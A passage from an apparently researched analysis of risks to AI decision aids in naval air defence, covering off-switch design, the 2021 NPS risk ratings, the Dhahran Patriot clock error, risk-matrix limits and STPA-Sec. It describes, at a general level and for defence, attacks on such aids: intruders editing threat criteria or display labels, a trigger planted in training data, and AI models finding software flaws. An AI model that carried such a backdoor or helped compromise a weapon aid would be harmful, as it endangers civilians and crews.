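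A minimum time on the fallback would prevent an enemy from forcing the crew to switch repeatedly. If the crew stays on the fallback for at least two minutes, the enemy can force only one switch during a two-minute attack. But a single false alarm then leaves the crew without the aid for the whole engagement, so the minimum makes most sense after an attack is confirmed.

The aid may still be faulty after the symptoms stop. IFALPA says the effects of false satellite signals can persist long after the signals end, possibly into the next flight, and asks pilots to log them so technicians can reset the equipment on the ground. A crew should therefore need stronger evidence to resume using the aid than to stop. Agreement with independent readings may be enough after a brief sensor fault, but after a suspected intrusion, technicians need to restore the aid from a clean copy first.

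### Who controls the off switch

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that authorised people must be able to reject or interrupt an AI system's output without breaking the rest of the work. If the switch that turns off the aid also blanks the radar display, an officer will hesitate to use it. Attackers may also target this safety switch, because anyone who gains control of it can shut the aid down.

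| Control | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Local, by one officer | Works without a link to shore | One mistaken or disloyal person can disable the aid |
| Remote, by headquarters | Can respond to a flaw across the fleet | One stolen account could disable every ship's aid, and jamming could block a genuine order |
| Local, by two people | Guards against one person's error or treachery | Takes longer, and fails if either person is unavailable |

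Remote control of the aids makes sense when headquarters discovers a flaw that crews cannot see. But it also lets a single failure affect aids across the fleet, as does relying on a supplier that can withdraw its service. Headquarters could get most of the benefit by sending a warning and letting each crew decide whether to keep using its aid, unless the flaw might make the aids fire weapons on their own.

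Two-person control is a poor rule for stopping an unsafe aid because both officers must reach the controls in time. If each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, and their chances are independent, both will succeed only 81 per cent of the time. If either can act alone, the chance that someone can stop the aid is 99 per cent. However, letting either officer act alone also makes a wrongful shutdown easier.

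A reasonable arrangement is to let any qualified officer on watch stop the aid, but to require two people to restore its power to fire. Requiring a second person may cause a short delay, but firing by hand during that time is usually less dangerous than letting a compromised aid fire. The stop control should physically cut the aid's connection to the launcher, because an intruder could make a button on the aid's own screen show "off" while the aid kept running.

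Local control also requires someone present to use it. *Losing the Loop*, a model of human involvement from INSS, a US military research institute, describes highly autonomous systems that humans no longer oversee at the moment of action. A destroyer in automatic mode still has a crew on board, but they can stop the aid in time only if someone is watching it and has authority to act without first calling the captain.

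## Cyber attack and internal failure compared as risks

Money that a navy spends on guarding the network is not available for better training data, more testing or more practice without the aid. To divide its budget sensibly, the navy needs to know whether a cyber attack or an internal failure (a harmful fault that no adversary caused) is more likely to make a ship fire wrongly or fail to fire.

The 2021 NPS risk study appears to be the most detailed public attempt to rate both cyber attack and internal failure as risks to an air-defence aid. It rated an attack over the network as a moderate risk and several internal failures as high risks. Its reasoning is sensible for chance faults but works less well for deliberate attacks.

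### The 2021 ratings

Cruz and colleagues began with a model of a generic engagement and looked for what could go wrong at each step. They then wrote three scenarios and traced each mishap back to the failures that could cause it, which gave them 29 "failure modes". They also listed ten hazards that affect any computer system.

They gave each item one of five likelihoods, from low to high, and one of five impacts, from negligible to critical. A risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, turned each pair into a low, moderate or high risk. The procedure came from the Risk Management Framework, which the US armed forces use to manage the security of their computer systems. These are the ratings for the ten common hazards:

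| Hazard | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disaster | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Power loss | Medium-high | Negligible | Low |
| Attack over the network | Medium-low | Critical | Moderate |
| Component failure | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Corrupt or incorrect data | Medium-high | Critical | High |
| User error or lack of training | High | Minor | Moderate |
| Out-of-date system | Medium-low | Minor | Low |
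| Insider threat | Medium | Critical | High |
| Weak access controls | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Encryption failure | Medium-low | Minor | Low |

Two of the ten risks, an attack over the network and an insider threat, are clearly deliberate acts. Both have a critical impact, but the insider threat is one step more likely, which makes it a high risk and the network attack a moderate one. The study therefore ranks attacks below internal failures only when the attacker has to break in from outside.

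The three scenarios concern a crew that distrusts its aid, an aid with poor training data, and two aids that disagree.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Failure modes | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile defence | A missile, probably nuclear, is heading for the United States, and the aid recommends a different response from the crew's own procedures | 13 | Moderate |
| Ship self-defence | An aid that has seen only harmless drone swarms fails to recognise an attack | 9 | High |
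| Defence of an airfield | One aid recommends engaging enemy bombers, while a local aid chooses the cruise missiles they have launched | 7 | High |

In the first scenario, the worst-rated failure is a human decision that comes too late; in the second, an ineffective recommendation from the aid; and in the third, a poor choice of forces to meet the threat. The study draws its three main risks from these scenarios: trust, training data and bias.

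Only two of the 29 failure modes are marked as adversarial, both in the ship scenario. One is a leak of training data to the enemy. The other is out-of-date data on enemy forces, which is hardly an attack, since an enemy can make the data out of date by fielding a new weapon, without interfering with the aid. The clearest attack that Cruz and colleagues describe, in which an enemy flies harmless drones to mislead the aid, is not listed as a separate failure mode.

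Two in 29 is a small share, mostly because of the scenarios the study used. A scenario about a break-in would have produced a longer list of attacks. An intruder could also cause many of the failures that the study treats as internal, such as the disagreement between the two aids at the airfield.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

Cruz and colleagues say plainly that they could not quantify the risks, because the aids were hypothetical. They relied on their own experience of assessing military computer systems and recommended numerical analysis once real aids exist. That was a fair way to start, but it means the ratings are informed opinions, and some of them conflict:

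- The concluding chapter calls the likelihood of the third scenario low, then scores it 4 out of 5. On the first rating, bias is the least likely of the three headline risks. On the second, it is the most likely.
- The same chapter gives the conflict between crew and aid a medium likelihood and a minor impact, then a medium-low likelihood and severe consequences.
- An aid's failure to give a timely recommendation in the missile scenario appears in the summary lists of both low and high risks.
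- The overall rating for each scenario is supposed to be an average. If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the ship scenario averages 2.2, which is closer to moderate than to the published rating of high.

The likelihoods for two of the common hazards also rest on opposite assumptions about updates. Corrupt data gets a medium-high likelihood because people may not install updates regularly, while an out-of-date system gets a medium-low one because the rules require regular updates.

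Network attack would get a high risk rating if its likelihood were rated one step higher, and these ratings are too imprecise for one step to mean much. The ranking may still be right.

### The case for ranking attack lower

According to the study, outdated data should take priority over cyber attack because both could have a critical impact, but outdated data is more frequent. An outside attacker must first reach the aid, and most such aids connect only to tactical systems within their own boundary, not to the internet. Data goes out of date on every ship, even without enemy action.

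Isolation keeps most attackers out, although tests of real weapon systems have shown that it is a weaker barrier than it sounds. Past cases also support the argument. The best-documented deaths from faulty air-defence decisions involved no known cyber attack, and in one case the cause was a very small clock error.

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to fire at a Scud that killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

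When the Patriot's radar detected something like a Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next, and the radar searched only there. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer converted to seconds by multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer stored only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about one ten-millionth of a second with every tick. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error grew to about a third of a second.

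| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The search area shifts by the clock error multiplied by the incoming missile's speed, which is about 2,000 metres per second based on these figures. The target would be outside the search area after roughly 20 hours of continuous operation, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

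On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had moved by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run the system for that long, and they did not work out when it would stop tracking altogether. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. In the meantime, restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have kept the error small.

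The Israelis had noticed the problem because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had portable recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

Nobody has shown that an attacker had any part in the *Vincennes* shootdown, the loss of the Tornado and the F-18 in 2003, or the destruction of Flight 752 in 2020 either. Together with Dhahran, these incidents killed 497 people. No death from the takeover of an engagement aid has been confirmed.

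This is strong evidence that internal failures deserve a large share of the budget, but weaker evidence that attacks are rare, because a capable enemy has had both a reason and an opportunity to attack an aid in only a few wars. If attackers interfered with one engagement in 20, there would still be about a 21 per cent chance of seeing no interference in a run of 30 engagements.

### An enemy chooses when to attack

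Engineers usually calculate risk from the probability of an unwanted event and the harm it would do. Berzins (2021), in *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*, points out that this calculation assumes the probability stays the same over time. For a navy, the probability changes, because hostile action is much more likely in war than in peace. Berzins's team at the Naval Postgraduate School looked for a risk analysis method that allowed for this change but did not find one.

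Suppose, as an invented example, that internal failures spoil one engagement decision in 1,000, in peace or war, and that attackers spoil none in peacetime but one in 50 at the start of a war. At the start of the war, attacks would then spoil 20 times as many decisions as internal failures.

| | Spoiled by internal failure | Spoiled by attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 peacetime decisions | 10 | 0 |
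| 100 decisions at the start of a war | 0.1 | 2 |

Internal failure does five times as much damage as attack over the whole period, but during the war attack does 20 times as much as internal failure. A navy that ranked its risks by the total would be prepared for peacetime decisions but badly exposed during the war, when it most needed the aid.

Since an enemy who has secretly got in will probably wait for the war, a long quiet period is little comfort.

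Security analysts often calculate risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance that someone attacks, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. In the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), a committee found that these three factors were a suitable way to break down risk. Multiplying them is more doubtful. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objects that the product ignores correlations between the factors, and that an intelligent attacker adapts to the defender's actions.

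An example shows the correlation. Suppose that maintenance leaves an aid exposed on one day in ten. Attacks succeed 90 per cent of the time on exposed days and always fail on other days, so the average vulnerability is 9 per cent. If an enemy attacks on 100 of 1,000 days, the formula gives nine successes. That is right for an enemy who picks days at random, but one who knows the maintenance schedule attacks only on the 100 exposed days and succeeds 90 times.

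Adaptation causes a different problem. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates it with two possible attacks. Attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success, and attack B has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one, which cuts the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000.

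Under the ordinary calculation, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should put all its resources into defending against B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, in which case the attacker chooses B. Otherwise the attacker chooses A.

- Heavy protection against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average.
- Light protection against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

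The gain is only about 7 per cent, and it disappears if the attacker's research is too weak to change the choice of target. Still, a defender who considers only today's probabilities would get the decision wrong. A navy that guarded its decision aids only against network attack could make the same mistake if an enemy tested the network, found no way in and bribed a technician instead.

Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five attacks. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably don't work. The middle attack is now the likely one, so the ranking is no longer accurate. Assessing the risks from storms and worn-out components does not change those risks in this way.

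Cox recommends that defenders predict the attacker's best response to each plan and then choose the plan that would do best against that response. This is sound advice, but the navy would also have to guess what the enemy wants and can do. Berzins lists a game-theoretic method for weapons safety as a subject for future research.

### Limits of the risk matrix

The risk matrix also makes it hard to compare rare attacks with common faults. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10 per cent. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and two people using it can reach opposite ratings for the same risk.

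The 2021 table rates both network attack and component failure as moderate risks, though they probably differ in size. The study defines its likelihood levels only in words, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that an attack, rated "medium-low" in likelihood and "critical" in severity, had a 2 per cent chance of happening each year and would cause 300 deaths, while a component failure, rated "medium" and "minor", had a 10 per cent chance and would cause one. The expected loss would be six deaths a year from attack and 0.1 from component failure, a ratio of 60. A reader can't tell from the study whether the real ratio is 60, 6 or less than 1.

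Cox found that risk matrices perform worst when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe. A matrix can then be "worse than useless", giving worse results than choosing at random. The ten common hazards as a whole do not fit that pattern, because their likelihoods and impacts, scored from 1 to 5, have a correlation of only about −0.1. But the pattern does fit this section's comparison of a rare, severe attack with the everyday faults of a computer system.

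*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) proposes replacing the labels with ranges of numbers and probability distributions. For network attack, that might mean writing "between 0.1 and 10 per cent in a year of war" instead of "medium-low". Such a wide range would show a commander how little is known about the likelihood. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes a more modest use for the matrices, as a screening tool to help decide which issues need treatment first. Used that way, a moderate rating with a critical impact is a reason to examine network attack more closely, not to give it lower priority.

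### One cause for several failures

Rating hazards one at a time also leaves out common causes, such as an attack on an aid that several of the ship's safeguards depend on. If three safeguards against a wrong engagement each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times (0.01³).

A single attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating all three safeguards is 100 times as likely to succeed as the three are to fail separately (1 in 1 million). Adding a fourth safeguard of the same quality would cut the chance of them all failing separately to 1 in 100 million. But if the fourth also depended on the aid, the attack would still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding.

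Accidents can have a common cause too. If one in 100 of each safeguard's failures comes from something that all three share, such as a power supply or a piece of code, all three fail together about once in 10,000 times. The Ariane 5 rocket lost both of its navigation units to a common cause. Common causes are therefore a reason to distrust any risk estimate that multiplies small probabilities together, whether the risk is a cyber attack or an internal failure.

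Attackers look for shared parts, which accidents affect only by chance. A fault in a shared password server might go unnoticed for years because nothing triggers it, but an intruder who finds the server will immediately understand what it gives access to.

Two of the ratings that Cruz and colleagues gave in 2021 look too low when cyber attacks are considered. They rated component failure as minor because most systems have spare parts that take over, but an intruder who has compromised the main computer's software has probably compromised the spare's as well. They rated user error as minor because the aid makes the recommendations, but after a takeover the user is one of the few safeguards left, and a user's error could be critical.

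### Faults that attackers can use

The risks of cyber attack and internal failure overlap because attackers often depend on other people's mistakes. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) reproduces a list of 31 possible causes of failure in AI systems. Only four are listed as adversarial attacks, but several others, such as mislabelled data and corrupted training data, could result from either an accident or an attack.

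They also describe an invented accident that shows the overlap. A ship at sea has to download new training data for a weapon over a poor connection. The download breaks off several times, and the checksums, short numbers used to check whether a file has arrived intact, are misplaced. The crew wrongly believes it has a good copy. No enemy is involved, but a crew that would load a damaged file without noticing would also load one an enemy had altered.

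An attacker could also have exploited the clock error at Dhahran without access to the computer. An enemy who knew about the 20-hour limit could have caused frequent false alarms, which might have kept the crew from risking even a 90-second restart, and then fired a real missile on the second day. There is no sign that Iraq knew about the limit.

Fixing such faults reduces both risks, so part of the budget does not need to be divided between them. Accurate records of what is in the training data, timely software updates, tested backups and tight access controls would be worth having even if nobody attacked. Other precautions help mainly against one risk, such as spare components against internal failure and guards at the door against intruders.

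*AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), a plan written for the US Navy, treats cyber security and tampering as one of three general safety risks of AI, alongside bias and unpredictability. In many organisations, however, safety engineers study accidents and security staff study attackers, and each group has its own standards.

### How the standards treat intent

The Pentagon's main standard for weapons safety is MIL-STD-882E. The Navy office that certifies weapons as safe uses it as its rule book, according to Nagy and Miller. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the 2012 text with a first set of changes. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend revising it or adopting a civilian standard instead.

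The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) aims, according to its foreword, to protect people from "accidental" harm. An airliner shot down after an enemy takes over a decision aid does not fit that wording neatly, because the crew did not mean to hit it but the enemy did. Certifiers can still consider attacks, and Nagy and Miller include them among the failures that the Navy office should consider. But a method designed for accidents does little to help an engineer work out what an enemy would try.

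For software, the standard bases the required thoroughness of code analysis and testing on how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has over the hardware. This avoids guesses about likelihood. The same approach would suit cyber attacks, whose likelihood is even harder to estimate.

However, Nagy and Miller's proposal for reducing this burden could be dangerous under attack. Inspecting a machine-learning model's code is impractical, so they propose involving a human in the function, which lowers its official criticality and removes the need for the inspection. A human check helps against ordinary errors, but if an intruder controls what the human sees, the check no longer works, and the aid may have been tested less because the check was in place.

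Security staff in the US government can use another document, NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012). It separates adversaries from accidents, equipment failures and natural events. The assessor rates an adversary's capability, its intent and how specifically it is targeting the organisation. The assessor then judges separately how likely the adversary is to try and how likely the attempt is to do harm, and combines the two.

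The 2021 rating of network attack would have been better if it had separated the likelihood of an attempt from the likelihood of success. In a war with a capable state, an attempt on a warship's decision aid is very likely, but success is much less certain. The "medium-low" rating combines the two, so a reader can't tell which likelihood would change if war broke out or if the navy connected the aid to a new network.

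William Young and Nancy Leveson of MIT described STPA-Sec in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014). It extends a safety method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and ask which commands or recommendations could lead to them. They look for causes only after that, and treat an enemy as one possible cause among others.

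| Method | Treatment of intent | Treatment of likelihood | Main weakness for a decision aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Aimed at accidental harm | Estimates how often a mishap will occur, or for software considers its degree of control | Little help in predicting an enemy |
| SP 800-30 | Rates the adversary's capability, intent and targeting | Separates the chance of an attempt from the chance that it does harm | Designed for information systems, where seconds rarely matter |
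| STPA-Sec | Includes deliberate acts among the possible causes | None | Does not show which problem to fix first |

### STPA-Sec applied to one recommendation

Suppose analysts want to prevent deaths on a civil aircraft. The dangerous state is a ship preparing to fire at an airliner. The analysts draw the ship as a control loop, in which sensors send data to the aid, the aid gives recommendations to the officer, the officer commands the launcher, and the sensors detect the result.

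They then consider four ways in which the aid's advice could be unsafe. It could recommend firing at an airliner. It could fail to recommend firing at a missile. It could give the right advice too late or in the wrong order. Or it could leave a recommendation to fire on the screen after the aircraft has identified itself. For the first of these, the analysts go round the loop looking for causes:

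| Part of the loop | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Rule that addresses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | A misaligned radar gives the wrong heading | An enemy transmits a false transponder code | A second, independent sensor must agree before the aid recommends firing |
| Threat library | The criteria for a missile are too broad | An intruder edits the criteria | Two people must approve every change |
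| Model | The training data contained few climbing airliners | Someone planted a trigger in the training data | A separate program blocks recommendations to fire at tracks climbing in a civil corridor |
| Display | A fault attaches the label to the wrong track | An intruder changes the label | The screen shows the radar's own height reading beside the label, by a route outside the aid |

Each rule covers both accidents and attacks, so the team can write it without first deciding which is more likely. This is the method's main advantage for a new kind of system with no operating history.

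Safeguards still have to be stronger against deliberate attacks than against accidents. A checksum will detect a file that a poor connection has damaged. It won't stop an attacker who alters the file and calculates a new checksum to match, so the crew needs a digital signature, which nobody can produce without a secret key. Similarly, a second radar of the same type protects against a misaligned antenna, but one set of false signals might deceive both radars. Engineers who design only for accidents may choose the right kind of safeguard but make it too weak to stop an attack.

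The method's weakness is that it can produce a very long list. This table has eight causes for one form of one recommendation, and a real aid makes many kinds of recommendation. The team still has to decide what to fix first, which requires at least a rough estimate of likelihood. It could use STPA-Sec to find the problems and the split likelihoods of SP 800-30 to rank them.

### AI that finds software flaws

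The 2021 likelihoods are also five years old. When Cruz and colleagues rated network attack, finding an unknown flaw in military software took a skilled person and often a lot of time. AI models can now do much of that work. Companies that offer the strongest models through their own computers can refuse suspicious requests or cut off a user, but they have no such control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models in cyber security by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

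In about six months, almost any armed force or criminal group could therefore have an ability that only a few companies control today. An attacker who reaches an aid would then be more likely to find a way to take it over. The ability would be less helpful for reaching an isolated aid.

Suppose an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the aid and, once there, a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw it can use, so its overall chance is 0.2 per cent. If AI raises the chance of finding a flaw to 60 per cent, the overall chance triples to 0.6 per cent. It cannot exceed 1 per cent unless the enemy also gets better at reaching the aid. AI may help the enemy do that by finding flaws in a supplier's computers or in another system on the ship's network, but being better at finding flaws does not help the enemy get a USB drive on board.

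So AI is a good reason to rate network attack higher than "medium-low", at least for a war with a capable state. Raising the rating one step would make it a high risk on the study's matrix, the same as insiders and corrupt data. Isolation matters more than before, because it limits how much an attacker gains from better tools.

The same tools can reduce both kinds of risk if the navy uses them before attackers do. An AI model that searches code for openings an attacker could use can also search for rounding errors like the one at Dhahran. A navy with access to the best closed models would have about six months to find and correct flaws before the same ability became freely available. That is long enough only if the corrections reach the ships quickly. In 1991 the new Patriot software took ten days to get to Dhahran. A ship that can be updated only in port, at the end of a seven-month deployment,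 could go the whole six months without receiving any corrections.
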